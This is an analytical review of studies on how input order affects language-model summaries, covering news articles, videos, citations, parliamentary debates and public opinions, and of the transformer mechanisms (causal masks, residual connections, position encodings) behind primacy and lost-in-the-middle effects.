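For the articles in favour, F was 9.25, which gives the published 0.072 if n is 240. Ma's analysis thus treated the 240 scores for each stance as independent, although they came from 40 articles with six scores each. This probably made the result look less certain than it is, although reusing material often has the opposite effect. Every article appeared equally often in every position, so differences between articles cancel out of the comparison, but the test still counted them as noise. The test would be too lenient only if the effect of position varied more between articles than their general similarity to the overviews did. The results for the three stances do not independently confirm one another, because their scores come from the same 240 overviews.

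Most of the articles were also too long for Ma's version of BERTScore. They ran from 300 to 1,600 words, and the model it used, RoBERTa-large, accepts only 512 tokens, or roughly 380 English words. Ma split the articles into chunks that fitted for SummaC but describes no such step for BERTScore, and the standard BERTScore software cuts off the excess. If that happened here, each overview was compared with only the opening of most articles. Cutting could not have created the primacy effect, since the same part of an article is kept in every order, but it would narrow the finding to a closer match with the opening of the first article.

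A BERTScore difference of 0.038 is hard to translate into anything a reader would notice. Ma's test statistics imply that the advantages of first place were about 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations, a tendency that is clear over many overviews but faint in any single one. If someone picked two overviews at random, one with the article of a given stance in first place and one with it in a later place, the overview with the article in first place would be closer to its article in roughly 61% to 68% of such pairs, compared with 50% if position made no difference.

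The score also doesn't show whether the overview gave the first article's side an extra sentence or only used some of its vocabulary. Ma thinks the model adopts the first article's wording and line of argument, which is plausible but untested. Wording alone could matter on this subject, because "pro-life" and "anti-abortion" describe the same people but have different slants.

### Political news from left, centre and right

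In a larger test of news summaries, *When Bigger Isn't Better* found no significant effect of order. The study gave 13 open models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, articles about 181 news events. Each event had three to nine articles, including at least one each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The study put an article of each leaning first in turn and compared the summaries with those from a random order, using five measures of fairness. None of the 195 comparisons was significant, and the average effect was 0.061 standard deviations.

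However, the measures weren't designed to detect a pull towards the first article. They score the summary as a whole, for example by the share of sentences with a neutral tone or the share of names from the articles that it keeps. Another measure is the gap between the most and the least represented political leaning. A summary might be 60% left-leaning, 10% centrist and 30% right-leaning when the left-leaning article comes first, but 30% left-leaning, 10% centrist and 60% right-leaning when the right-leaning article comes first. The gap is 50 points in both cases, so this measure would not change even though the dominant leaning depends on the order.

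The absence of any significant results is a little odd, because about ten of the 195 comparisons should have passed the usual 5% threshold by chance even if order had no effect. The tests may have been too strict, which would happen if they treated two summaries of the same event as unrelated. Comparing with a random order also weakens the contrast, because a random order sometimes puts a left-leaning article first. The study is good evidence that order doesn't greatly change the overall fairness of these models' summaries, but much weaker evidence that the first article has no extra influence.

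The political articles in each set covered one event and probably repeated one another, while Ma matched articles only by topic and length. A preference for one article is therefore easier to detect in Ma's collection.

### Videos in rotation

*A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* covers nine models that can process video, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The researchers gave each model two or four clips of up to two minutes each, showing cooking, household activities, leisure or news, and asked for a separate summary of each clip. They rotated the clips so that each appeared once in every position.

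For everything except news, the researchers measured coverage as the share of sentences in a human-written description whose content also appeared in the model's summary. They used GPT-5.1 to make these judgements, and its scores agreed with the average human score almost as well as the human scorers agreed with one another. News descriptions were very short, so the researchers instead measured how much of each description's wording reappeared in the summary.

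With four clips and coverages C₁ to C₄, two numbers describe the effect of position:

directional bias = (−C₁ − C₂/3 + C₃/3 + C₄) ÷ (C₁ + C₂ + C₃ + C₄)

middle gap = (C₂ + C₃)/2 − (C₁ + C₄)/2

A negative directional bias means primacy and a positive one means recency. A negative middle gap means the two middle clips had lower coverage than the first and last. On short household clips, Qwen3-VL-8B's coverage from the first position to the last was 43.9%, 41.2%, 40.5% and 42.9%. The directional bias of these averages is under 1%, but coverage of the middle clips was 2.6 points lower on average than coverage of the first and last.

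The nine models did not share Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for the first item. Each model summarised four clips at a time in six settings, which differed in subject and clip length. Of the 54 results, 26 leaned towards earlier clips and 28 towards later ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned towards later clips in all six settings. It was more common for the middle clips to fare worse than the first and last, which happened in 38 of the 54 results, but the average gap was only about 0.9 points.

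Most of these numbers are too noisy to interpret one by one, because each setting had only 27 groups of clips, the temperature was 0.9, and there was no same-order control. The researchers also ran Qwen3-VL-8B on short clips in all 24 possible orders. Its middle gap on household clips shrank from 2.6 points to 0.5, and the average gap over the four subjects fell from 1.1 to 0.4. With only two clips, the biases were sometimes much larger. On the same short household clips, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a bias of 17.9% towards the second clip, while GPT-5.4 had a bias of 15.0% towards the first.

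The task also differs from Ma's in that each clip got its own summary, so a favoured clip could not take space from the others in a shared text. The video results therefore don't contradict Ma's, but they are evidence against a general rule that models favour whatever comes first.

The researchers tried simple remedies, but telling the model to give every clip equal attention had no reliable effect. In one case it made coverage more even, partly by reducing coverage of the first and last clips. Asking for longer summaries didn't help either. On the longer household clips, the middle gap grew from 2.3 points with two sentences per clip to 4.2 points with six.

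Requesting one summary at a time, while still showing InternVL3.5-14B all four clips, raised its average coverage in all six settings. The position that had been weakest in each setting gained 2.9 points on average, compared with 1.2 for the others. Part of that extra gain is probably chance, because the lowest of four noisy scores tends to rise on a second measurement. With two clips, the same method lowered average coverage in every setting.

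### Which sources an answer cites

AI search engines cite their sources, so researchers can also use citations to see which documents an answer uses. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) gave two small models 100 real questions with eight web sources each and showed the sources in eight different orders, collecting 9,600 answers. GPT-5.4 nano cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first and in 43% when it came last. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite cited it in 57% to 59% of answers regardless of its position. The margin of error for Gemini's difference between first and last place was about two percentage points, which rules out all but a very small effect.

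Google's models showed primacy in Ma's overviews, recency in the video summaries and neither in these citations. The tasks also differed, so it is unclear how much of this variation comes from the models, but a result for one Gemini model does not reliably predict the result for another.

A model's citations in ordinary use can make the effect of position look much larger than it is, because search engines put the most relevant pages first. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) had GPT-5.4 search the web and answer everyday questions. It cited 85.1% of the documents that first appeared at the top of a list of search results and 42.8% of those that first appeared in fifth place. Much of this difference may reflect the quality of the pages.

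To separate the two, Selvam and Ghosh found 113 pairs of documents that supported the same fact and appeared in the same search results. They swapped the positions of the documents in each pair, kept the rest of the conversation fixed and had the model write its answer again. Placing a document higher raised its chance of being cited by 7.9 points, which was not significant after correction for the number of tests. In 56 further pairs, the difference was exactly zero, with a margin of error of 5.4 points. When the researchers repeated identical requests, 15% of the decisions about whether to cite a document changed.

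*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) reports a similar null result, based on estimates of how much each document contributed to an answer rather than on citations. The first documents contributed most when the documents were in order of relevance, but when they were shuffled, the average contribution was about the same at every position.

In *What Gets Cited*, Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026) ran 252,000 trials with six models and two sources at a time. They found that position in the list was one of the strongest influences on which source the answer cited *first*. This result is still compatible with a balanced answer, because a model that discusses its sources in the order it read them will always cite the first one first, even if it gives both equal space.

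Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the wording of prompts and documents. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order (2026)*, Gemma 4 read two contradictory texts. Changing how the prompt presented the sources moved the model's answer about four times as far as changing their order. The effect of order itself varied at least fivefold, depending on the headers and on how much text the two documents repeated word for word. Under those conditions, a single number for a model's position bias would mean little.

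### Finding the majority among 2,000 texts

To report that most guests were satisfied, a model summarising reviews has to judge correctly which opinion is more common. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) tested this by asking 15 models which of two labels, such as positive or negative sentiment, was more common in a set of short texts. In the main test, 1,100 texts had one label and 900 had the other. The researchers used only texts that two of the models had labelled correctly when shown them one at a time, so the individual texts should have been easy.

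They arranged each set in seven ways, including a random shuffle and orders with the majority in one block at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. The table shows the seven models that gave a usable answer at least 97% of the time. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

| Model | Average accuracy (%) | Best order minus worst (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 75.2 | 50.0 |
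| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.2 | 46.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55.3 | 55.9 |

Chance alone would produce some gap between the best and worst of seven results, but not one this large. With 30 runs per order, a model that guessed every time would show a gap of about 25 points. The models generally did best when the majority came first, and more than half did worst when it was in the middle.

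Order may matter partly because models focus on the early texts. In most runs, the written reasoning of four models mentioned fewer than a quarter of the texts, mainly from the first 200. A model that counted only the first 200 texts would always be right when the majority came first and always wrong when it came last. If the texts were shuffled randomly, it would still be right about 92% of the time, so a test that used only shuffled sets would barely show that the model had ignored nine-tenths of the input.

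Skipping texts can't be the whole explanation, because the order still mattered with only 100 texts, when the models mentioned nearly all of them in their reasoning. Telling three of the models to process every text, or to count in groups and add up the totals, didn't consistently help either.

Sorting texts into blocks by opinion is an extreme arrangement, although a website that lists reviews by star rating does this. Less extreme orders may do less damage. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, two models' summaries of 500 and 1,000 public comments showed no consistent trend by the comments' position in the input.

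## Parliamentary debates and public opinions

Readers of a parliamentary debate summary want to know who took which side, while readers of a hotel review summary rarely care which guest said what. A debate summary can be unfair to a speaker if it leaves out their argument or credits it to someone else.

Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic and Domain-Specific Bias in Parliamentary Debate Summarisation*, tested summaries of European Parliament debates. The first version of the paper covered four models and 93 debates from 2019 to 2025. The results below come from a later version, which covers five mostly newer models and 50 debates from 2005 and 2006, with 1,242 speeches by 708 people. The researchers chose those years because they needed official translations to compare languages, and the Parliament was still publishing them then.

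In most of the models, a speaker's place in the debate strongly affected how well the summary represented them. The DeliberationBank study, which collected opinions from members of the public, looked for a similar effect and found none.

### Recovering each speaker from the summary

Cunningham and colleagues had a model summarise a whole debate. They then gave the summary and one speaker's name to a different model, Qwen3-30B, and asked it to reconstruct which issues the speaker raised and what position, arguments and proposals they put forward. They compared the reconstruction with the original speech using BERTScore. If the summary leaves a speaker out, there is nothing to reconstruct and the score is close to zero. If it credits the speaker's argument to a colleague, the reconstruction won't match the speech.

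The researchers illustrate the method with an invented debate about office spending. John wants more money for doughnuts, Paul calls that a waste, and Ringo would rather buy pastries. The table compares two ways of scoring four summaries of this debate.

| Summary | Whole summary scored at once | Average over the three speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's views swapped | 0.72 | 0.50 |
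| Ringo left out | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Faithful but reworded | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Scoring the whole summary at once gives the harmless rewording the lowest score, below a summary that reverses two people's opinions. Scoring speaker by speaker ranks the two real errors lowest, but only by a margin of 0.05 or 0.06. Rewording alone still lowers the score by about 0.2, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that the summary kept half of a speech.

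The method also depends on Qwen3-30B reading the summaries correctly. On 147 speeches, the researchers repeated the reconstruction with three other models, and the scores from any two of the four models correlated at 0.74 or higher. Three experts also checked the reconstructions for 30 speakers and rated 96% accurate. Thirty is a small sample, but reconstruction errors are unlikely to explain differences as large as the ones below.

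### Early, middle and late speakers

To measure the effect of speaking order, Cunningham and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores of each model. If x is the speaker's place in the debate, from 0 for the start to 1 for the end, and μ is the expected score, then for an ordinary summary

ln(μ ÷ (1 − μ)) = β₀ + β₁x + β₂x²

The logarithm keeps μ between 0 and 1. A negative β₁ means that scores fall at least early in the debate, and a positive β₂ bends the curve upwards, as in a U. For Claude Sonnet 4, the right-hand side is −0.174 − 4.410x + 3.311x². In the middle of the debate, where x is 0.5, this is −1.55, which corresponds to a score of 0.17.

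The same calculation with the other published coefficients gives the expected scores for flat summarisation, in which the model reads the whole debate in one prompt:

| Model | Start of debate | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

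Claude Sonnet 4 represented the first speakers almost as well as GPT-5 did, but its score for speakers in the middle was less than half of GPT-5's. Both Claude models favoured early speakers, while Phi-4 and Gemma 3 tended to favour late ones and left out many of the speakers in the middle. An average of 0.08 can therefore include speakers who weren't mentioned at all. If the speakers who did appear scored 0.4, for example, four out of five would be missing.

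Cunningham and colleagues conclude that every model except GPT-5 favours both early and late speakers over those in the middle, because β₂ is positive and significant in the other four. The advantage for late speakers is doubtful in the Claude models. Sonnet 4's fitted curve reaches its lowest point, 0.16, about two-thirds of the way through and then rises to 0.22. But a parabola that falls and flattens out must then rise, so the fitted curve could rise even if the real scores fell and then stayed level.

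The researchers write that GPT-5 alone among the five models shows no speaker-order bias, but later that all the models show a strong one. The table of coefficients supports something in between. GPT-5's scores decline significantly over the debate, but only at the weaker of the table's two significance levels, and there is no sign of a U-shaped pattern. The scores fall from 0.50 to 0.40, a much smaller drop than Sonnet 4's 0.29 between the start and middle.

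The statistical significance of the results may be overstated. All the speeches in one debate share a single summary, so their scores aren't independent, and the regression formula has no term for the debate. The large effects would probably remain significant in an analysis that accounted for this, but GPT-5's might not.

### What speaking order may stand for

The researchers observed the order in which people spoke rather than shuffling the speeches, and in a parliament that order depends on speakers' roles. A European Parliament debate usually opens with the member responsible for the report under discussion and someone from the European Commission. The main speakers for the party groups follow, and members with less prominent roles come later. The Commission often replies at the end.

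A sensible human summariser might give more space to the opening speeches because they set out the proposal, and to the closing reply because it answers the objections. Members who speak in the middle may repeat earlier points. Some of what looks like position bias could therefore be a reasonable response to who was speaking and what they said.

But roles can't explain all of it, because all five models read the same debates. Phi-4 and Gemma 3 scored higher at the end, whereas every model should have favoured the opening speeches if those mattered more. GPT-5 scored 0.42 for speakers in the middle, so their speeches contained something to report. Differences in summary length may account for part of the gap between models, since a longer summary has room for more names.

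A better test would have the models summarise the same speeches in several orders, with each speaker's name and role attached. Shuffling would separate some replies from the remarks they answer, so order invariance suits a debate less well than a collection of reviews. But the test would show whether moving a speaker from the middle to the front makes the summary represent them better when their role and words stay the same.

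The measure also involves a choice of values. Cunningham and colleagues define a summary as fair if it represents all speakers with equal accuracy. A newspaper would not report a debate that way, but equal treatment is easier to defend in an official public record, especially since party groups generally speak in order of size. If a model's summary covers only the first few speeches, it leaves out the smaller groups.

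### Asking for equal attention, and summarising in stages

The simplest remedy is to tell the model that it must give equal attention to all speakers. Cunningham and colleagues tried this, and it didn't significantly change the effect of speaking order in any of the five models. The instruction lowered GPT-5's expected score from 0.50 to 0.32 for speakers at the start of the debate, from 0.42 to 0.28 in the middle and from 0.40 to 0.24 at the end. Phi-4's scores fell slightly too. Perhaps GPT-5 mentioned each speaker too briefly for their argument to be reconstructed, but the scores aren't enough to confirm this.

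Hierarchical summarisation worked better. The model first summarises each speech separately, under the headings of issue, position, argument and proposal, so the speaker's place in the debate can't affect these summaries. The one-level method apparently then combines them directly into a summary of the debate. The two-level method first combines the entries under each heading across all the speeches, then merges the results.

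These are the expected scores for both methods, again calculated from the published coefficients:

| Model | One level: start | Middle | End | Two levels: start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
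| Gemma 3 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

With two levels, the curve became significantly flatter in all five models. For Sonnet 4, the gap between the start and middle of the debate shrank from 0.29 to 0.12, and Phi-4 treated speakers almost equally wherever they spoke. The expected score averaged over the whole debate also rose for four models and barely changed for Haiku 4.5.

Part of the improvement in evenness comes from treating the early speakers worse. Sonnet 4's first speakers lost about as much as its middle speakers gained. Haiku 4.5's first speakers fell from 0.35 to 0.26, while the middle rose only from 0.18 to 0.21. Gemma 3 treated all speakers much the same with two levels, but their scores were so low, at about 0.09, that most of them must have been hard to find in the summary.

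One level of summarising had much less effect. It made the curve significantly flatter only for GPT-5, where it was least needed, and the changes for the two Claude models were not significant. For Phi-4 and Gemma 3, the published coefficients imply a deeper U, with a large bonus for the last speakers. That contradicts the researchers' statement that hierarchical summarisation consistently reduced the bias. It would also mean that Phi-4 represented the last speaker at 0.55, a higher score than GPT-5 ever reached. A misprint in the table is at least as likely as a real effect of that size, so it is safest to draw no conclusion about one-level summaries from the small models.

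Cunningham and colleagues attribute their method's success to the fixed headings, since earlier hierarchical methods had failed on documents without a clear structure. But they didn't test a version with the same number of steps and no headings, so the headings may matter less than the shorter inputs.

### Language and party

The language a speaker used mattered less than when they spoke in the debate. The researchers sorted the Parliament's languages by number of Wikipedia articles, a rough guide to how much text in each language the models had seen in training. The models then summarised each debate twice, once from the original multilingual transcript and once from the official English translation. Speeches in languages with fewer articles scored lower, and the researchers were surprised that using the translation made no difference.

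The researchers suspect that the official translations had already lost some content, because the Parliament's translators often worked through a third language. The measure itself may be another reason. In this comparison, they always matched the English reconstruction with the original-language speech, using a small multilingual model that they acknowledge has limits. If that model is worse at matching English with Estonian, for example, Estonian speakers would score lower whichever version the summariser had read.

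The effect of party was harder to assess because speaking order also affected the summaries. Phi-4 and Gemma 3 left so many speakers out of their flat summaries that no difference between parties could be detected. Once hierarchical summarisation had evened out the order effect, Phi-4 represented left-of-centre groups better than other groups. The Claude models had the same tendency. Their summaries included more of what left-of-centre speakers said, which seems to be the main reason for the difference. The party comparison accounted for speaking order but not for the length or style of the speeches, which may also differ between groups.

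### Opinions without names

DeliberationBank contains 3,000 written opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions. Half of the questions are open-ended, such as how to improve tipping, and half ask for a position, such as whether social media should require real names. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, the researchers had 18 models summarise these opinions. They then used DeliberationJudge, a small model they had trained on human ratings, to score each summary against every opinion in the summariser's input.

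The order test used GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B. The researchers compared the scores of opinions at different positions in lists of 500 and 1,000. They found no consistent trend and concluded that order does not meaningfully affect the summaries.

That conclusion is broader than the test supports. The opinions seem to have stayed in one fixed order, so each position always held the same opinion, and any effect of position could be detected only if it stood out from the differences between the opinions themselves. The test can show whether early opinions do better on average, but not whether shuffling the list would have changed a summary.

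### How the claim of order bias changed

An earlier abstract of *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, still displayed on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's page for the paper, warns that language models risk underrepresenting minority perspectives "and exhibiting bias with respect to the input order". The later abstract drops the words about order but keeps the rest of the warning, and the main text of that version instead reports a null result for input order.

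The change is smaller than it may look. The earlier abstract mentions order only as a known risk, when explaining why the study is needed. Its summary of the results includes the underrepresentation of minority positions but not order. The revision is also incomplete. The later version's list of contributions still includes "order bias" among the systematic biases that the study identifies, which contradicts its own experiment and is probably left over from the older text.

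*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) repeats the old claim, citing the study as having demonstrated that language models' summaries are sensitive to the order of the input. The experiment in the study's current version suggests the opposite.

### Minority opinions

The evidence on minority views is much stronger. For each of two questions, on tariffs and on how AI has changed people's lives, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions and asked participants whether they thought their view differed from that of most Americans. The summaries were worse at representing the participants who said yes. The gap reached 0.08 in some models' summaries on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI.

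People can be wrong about how unusual they are, so the researchers also identified minorities by computer. They converted each opinion into a list of 384 numbers, so that opinions with similar meanings lie close together. They then grouped the opinions by stance or topic and looked for isolated ones within each group:

outlier score = average density around the opinion's 20 nearest neighbours ÷ density around the opinion itself

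A score well above 1 means that an opinion lies in a sparser region than its neighbours do. For tariffs, the researchers treated the highest-scoring 10% of opinions in each group as the minority. One participant argued that tariffs help to restart conversations about race. Another, answering the question about AI, had used it to learn to brew kombucha.

The two definitions picked out largely different people, with an overlap of less than 10%. Those who felt they were in the minority had often written something ordinary, for example that they were unsure what tariffs would do. But both groups fared worse than everyone else. For the unusual opinions, the average gap over all ten questions was 0.036. When the researchers picked groups of the same size at random, the gap was only 0.001, so the minority's smaller size doesn't explain the result.

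The scores run from 0 to 1, and the researchers converted the human ratings so that one point on the original five-point scale equals 0.125. A gap of 0.036 is therefore only about 0.3 of a rating point, but it is half the difference between the overall scores of the best and worst of the 18 models (0.072).

It is less clear whether the gap is unfair. A short summary of 1,000 opinions about AI can leave out kombucha without failing a reader who wants the main points. But officials may need to hear a rare argument against a policy precisely because few people thought of it. DeliberationJudge's scores don't distinguish between these two kinds of omission.

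The minority gap shows that DeliberationJudge can detect a difference of 0.036 when enough opinions are averaged. In the order test, an opinion's place in the list probably had a smaller effect than that on how well the summary represented it, or at least no consistent effect in one direction. The comparison is approximate because the minority gap averages many more summaries than the order test, which used two models.

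### Why one study found an effect and the other did not

Cunningham and colleagues give a speaker's argument a good score only if it appears in the summary under the speaker's name, whereas DeliberationJudge gives an opinion a good score if it resembles something in the summary, regardless of who expressed it.

A model that strongly favours early text can look fair when scored by DeliberationJudge and biased when scored by the European Parliament method. In the example of the ten residents who comment on closing a street, suppose the second and the ninth both worry about deliveries to shops. If a model uses only the early comments and writes that residents are concerned about deliveries, DeliberationJudge would credit both residents equally. If the summary instead named the second resident as the source, the European Parliament method would give the second a good score and the ninth almost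 nothing.

If a list of 1,000 opinions is in random order, the first 200 will usually reflect the overall balance, as with the 2,000 shuffled texts, and contain most of the common arguments. A model that ignored the other 800 could therefore write nearly the same summary as one that read everything, and the opinions at the end would score as well as those at the beginning. In the main benchmark, average scores rose with the number of opinions up to about 100 and then levelled off. This could mean that further opinions add little, or that the models make little use of them.

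Differences between the models explain less. GPT-5-mini had the highest overall score of the 18 models and Qwen3-30B the second lowest, but neither showed a trend in the order test. This makes it less likely that GPT-5-mini showed no trend simply because the test was too easy for it. Claude Sonnet 4 came third on public opinions, just behind GPT-5, but had one of the steepest declines in the parliamentary debates, so a model that summarises opinions well can evidently still lose track of named speakers. Very small models are a partial exception, since Phi-4 and Gemma 3 did badly on the debates in every respect, and the order test on opinions included no model comparable to Gemma 3.

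DeliberationJudge could easily have missed a disadvantage of 0.01 or 0.02 for opinions in the middle of the list. Its scores are noisy, and a model trained to predict ratings tends to give middling scores in uncertain cases, which makes real differences look smaller. The minority result shows that it can detect some differences, so it is unlikely to have missed anything as large as the drop that Sonnet 4 showed in the debates.

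The most likely explanation is therefore that public opinions overlap and parliamentary speakers have names. The fixed roles of early and late speakers probably add to the contrast. Researchers could check this by scoring the same summaries with both methods. If the models covered the middle speakers' views but dropped their names, the reconstruction score would fall for those speakers, while a score like DeliberationJudge's would not. If the summaries also left out the views, both scores would fall.

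Neither study tested whether changing the order changes which individual opinions appear in the summary. This can happen without any trend by position, just as answers can flip without one. If 20 people hold rare views and each shuffle puts a random five of them in the summary, summaries from two different orders would share, on average, only one or two of the five.

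## Why transformers respond to order

Shuffling ten hotel reviews changes none of their words, so a transformer's response to the shuffle must come from how it handles position. A transformer passes information between tokens only through a mechanism called attention, which on its own gives the same results in any order. Designers add several parts that make order matter, and training determines how much it matters.

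### Attention as a weighted average

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and updates it in a series of layers. Each layer computes three further lists for every token, called its query, key and value. To update token i, the layer compares that token's query with the keys of all the tokens, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and averages the values:

output for token i = aᵢ₁v₁ + aᵢ₂v₂ + … + aᵢₙvₙ

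The weight aᵢⱼ is large when the query of token i closely matches the key of token j. Suppose a token gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three tokens whose values are 10, 20 and 40. The output is 5 + 6 + 8 = 19. If the three tokens change order, each keeps its weight and value, because both depend only on its content, so the output is still 19.

*Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives the general proof. If X is the list of inputs and P is any shuffle, then

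attention(PX) = P × attention(X)

which means that reordering the inputs only reorders the outputs. The other steps in each layer process one token at a time, so adding more layers doesn't change this.

A model built this way couldn't distinguish "the guest blamed the hotel" from "the hotel blamed the guest".

### The causal mask

Language models learn by predicting the next token, so during training no token may have access to later ones. A causal mask blocks this access by setting the attention weights of all later tokens to zero. *Transformer Dissection* (2019) proves that, with such a mask, shuffling the inputs to attention no longer simply shuffles its outputs in the same way. In a prompt with ten reviews, the model processes the first review without access to the others, and the tenth with access to all nine before it. Moving a review therefore changes which other reviews the model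 can use when processing it.

The mask also gives early tokens more influence. A simplified illustration has four tokens, each of which gives equal weight to itself and every earlier token. After one layer, the fourth token's output is a quarter of each token. In the second layer it averages four outputs again, but these are now mixtures. The first token's output consists entirely of token 1, the second's is half token 1, the third's is a third and the fourth's is a quarter. The share of token 1 in the final result is therefore

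¼ × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼) = 0.52

The same calculation gives 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06 for tokens two to four. Token 1's share grows because it reaches the last token both directly and through every token in between. After ten such layers, its share would exceed 99%.

Real attention isn't uniform, but Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that the drift doesn't depend on uniform weights. As long as the model's parameters stay within fixed bounds, the share of token j after t layers is at most

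C × (1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵗ

where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. The share of every token except the first shrinks towards zero as layers accumulate, and the bound falls faster for later tokens. The proof works because the formula that turns scores into weights never produces an exact zero, so each token keeps some link to every earlier one. Limiting each token to a window of recent tokens slows the drift without stopping it.

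If trained models followed this theorem to its limit, a deep model would use almost nothing but its first token. The theorem omits a standard component that counteracts this drift toward the first token.

### Residual connections

A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so each token keeps part of its earlier representation. In the illustration, each layer now averages its input equally with the attention output. The table gives each token's share of the last token's final representation.

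| Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, attention only | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Two, with residual connections | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| Six, with residual connections | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

With four tokens and two layers, the residual connections produce a U-shape before any training. With six layers, the U-shape disappears and the first token dominates again. But four tokens is an unusually short input. With 2,048 tokens and 24 layers of this kind, the last token would still have about 85 times the share of the one before it, although the first few tokens would have most of the total.

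Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derived exact formulas for this model and compared them with a real 24-layer design, Qwen2-0.5B. Chowdhury gave the network random parameters and measured how strongly a tiny change to each of 2,048 tokens would alter the last token's final representation. In this untrained network, the effect was U-shaped across positions, and the ranking of positions had a correlation of 0.99 with the theory's.

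The U-shape remained after training. The strongest position had about 100 times the influence of the weakest before training and about 1,000 times afterwards. Chowdhury concludes that standard training doesn't overcome the weakness in the middle, but doesn't claim that influence directly measures how well a model retrieves facts. A model can give little weight to the middle on average and still find a particular fact there when a question requires it.

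Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, studied ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They measured how much attention contributed to each layer's output, rather than assuming an equal mixture of attention and the residual connection, and used those proportions to predict each position's influence. They scored predictions by their distance from the measured influence, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the largest possible error. Over three collections of text, the average distance was 0.62 for a theory without residual connections, 0.60 for an equal mixture and 0.09 for the measured proportions. So the proportions matter at least as much as the presence of a residual connection.

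Chowdhury objects that proportions measured in trained models already reflect training, so they can't show the effect of the design alone. The objection is fair, but it doesn't weaken the result as a description of trained models.

Neither study shows that a U-shape is unavoidable. In *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, Huan and Yuan (2026) analysed a continuous mathematical version of a transformer. They found that a causal mask can strengthen early positions and residual connections can preserve an advantage for positions at the end, but neither alone forces a U-shape. The shape also depends on the model's parameters, the data and how the model turns its final representations into an output.

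### Position encodings

Most transformers also use position encodings, which explicitly mark where each token is. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, adds a different list of numbers at each position. Other models adjust the attention scores according to the distance between tokens. A decay mask, for example, subtracts a fixed amount from the score for every token of distance, which favours recent text.

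Over many layers, this decay competes with the causal mask. Wu and colleagues show that the influence of a token x places back, after t layers, is roughly proportional to

(number of ways to choose x items from t + x) × e^(−mx)

The first factor reflects the number of routes through intermediate tokens, which grows with distance, and the second is the decay. Their product is largest at a distance of about t ÷ (eᵐ − 1). If m is 0.1, that is about 228 tokens back after 24 layers and 456 after 48. A deeper model therefore gives more influence to earlier text, even though its encoding favours recent text in every layer.

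Many newer open models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position. The attention score between two tokens then depends on the distance between them as well as their content. Different parts of a query rotate at different speeds. For the slowest part, Wu and colleagues proved that the attention weight falls roughly as e^(−cx²θ²), where x is the distance between the tokens, θ is the rotation per token (typically about 1/10,000), and c is a constant. If c were 1, the weight would fall by 1% at a distance of 1,000 tokens and by 63% at 10,000.

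Chowdhury, however, found that removing RoPE from the untrained Qwen2 model left its U-shape almost unchanged. This is compatible with Wu and colleagues' proof, which assumes that the query and key point in nearly the same direction before rotation. In an untrained model their directions are random, and rotating a random direction gives another random direction. How strongly RoPE favours nearby text therefore depends on the queries and keys the model learns.

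### Attention sinks and document boundaries

In many trained models, the first token receives a large share of the attention, even if it is only a formatting marker. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Wu and colleagues' theory correctly predicts where sinks form. When each token can attend only to a window of recent tokens, the sink appears at the start of the whole input, not at the start of each window. When all tokens can attend to a shared block at the beginning, every token in that block becomes a sink.

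A sink doesn't directly explain why a model would favour the first hotel review, because the first token of a prompt usually belongs to the instructions. *Attention Basin* (Yi, Ling and colleagues, 2026) measured how much attention the tokens of a question gave to each whole document, using ten models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Documents near the beginning and end received more attention than those in the middle.

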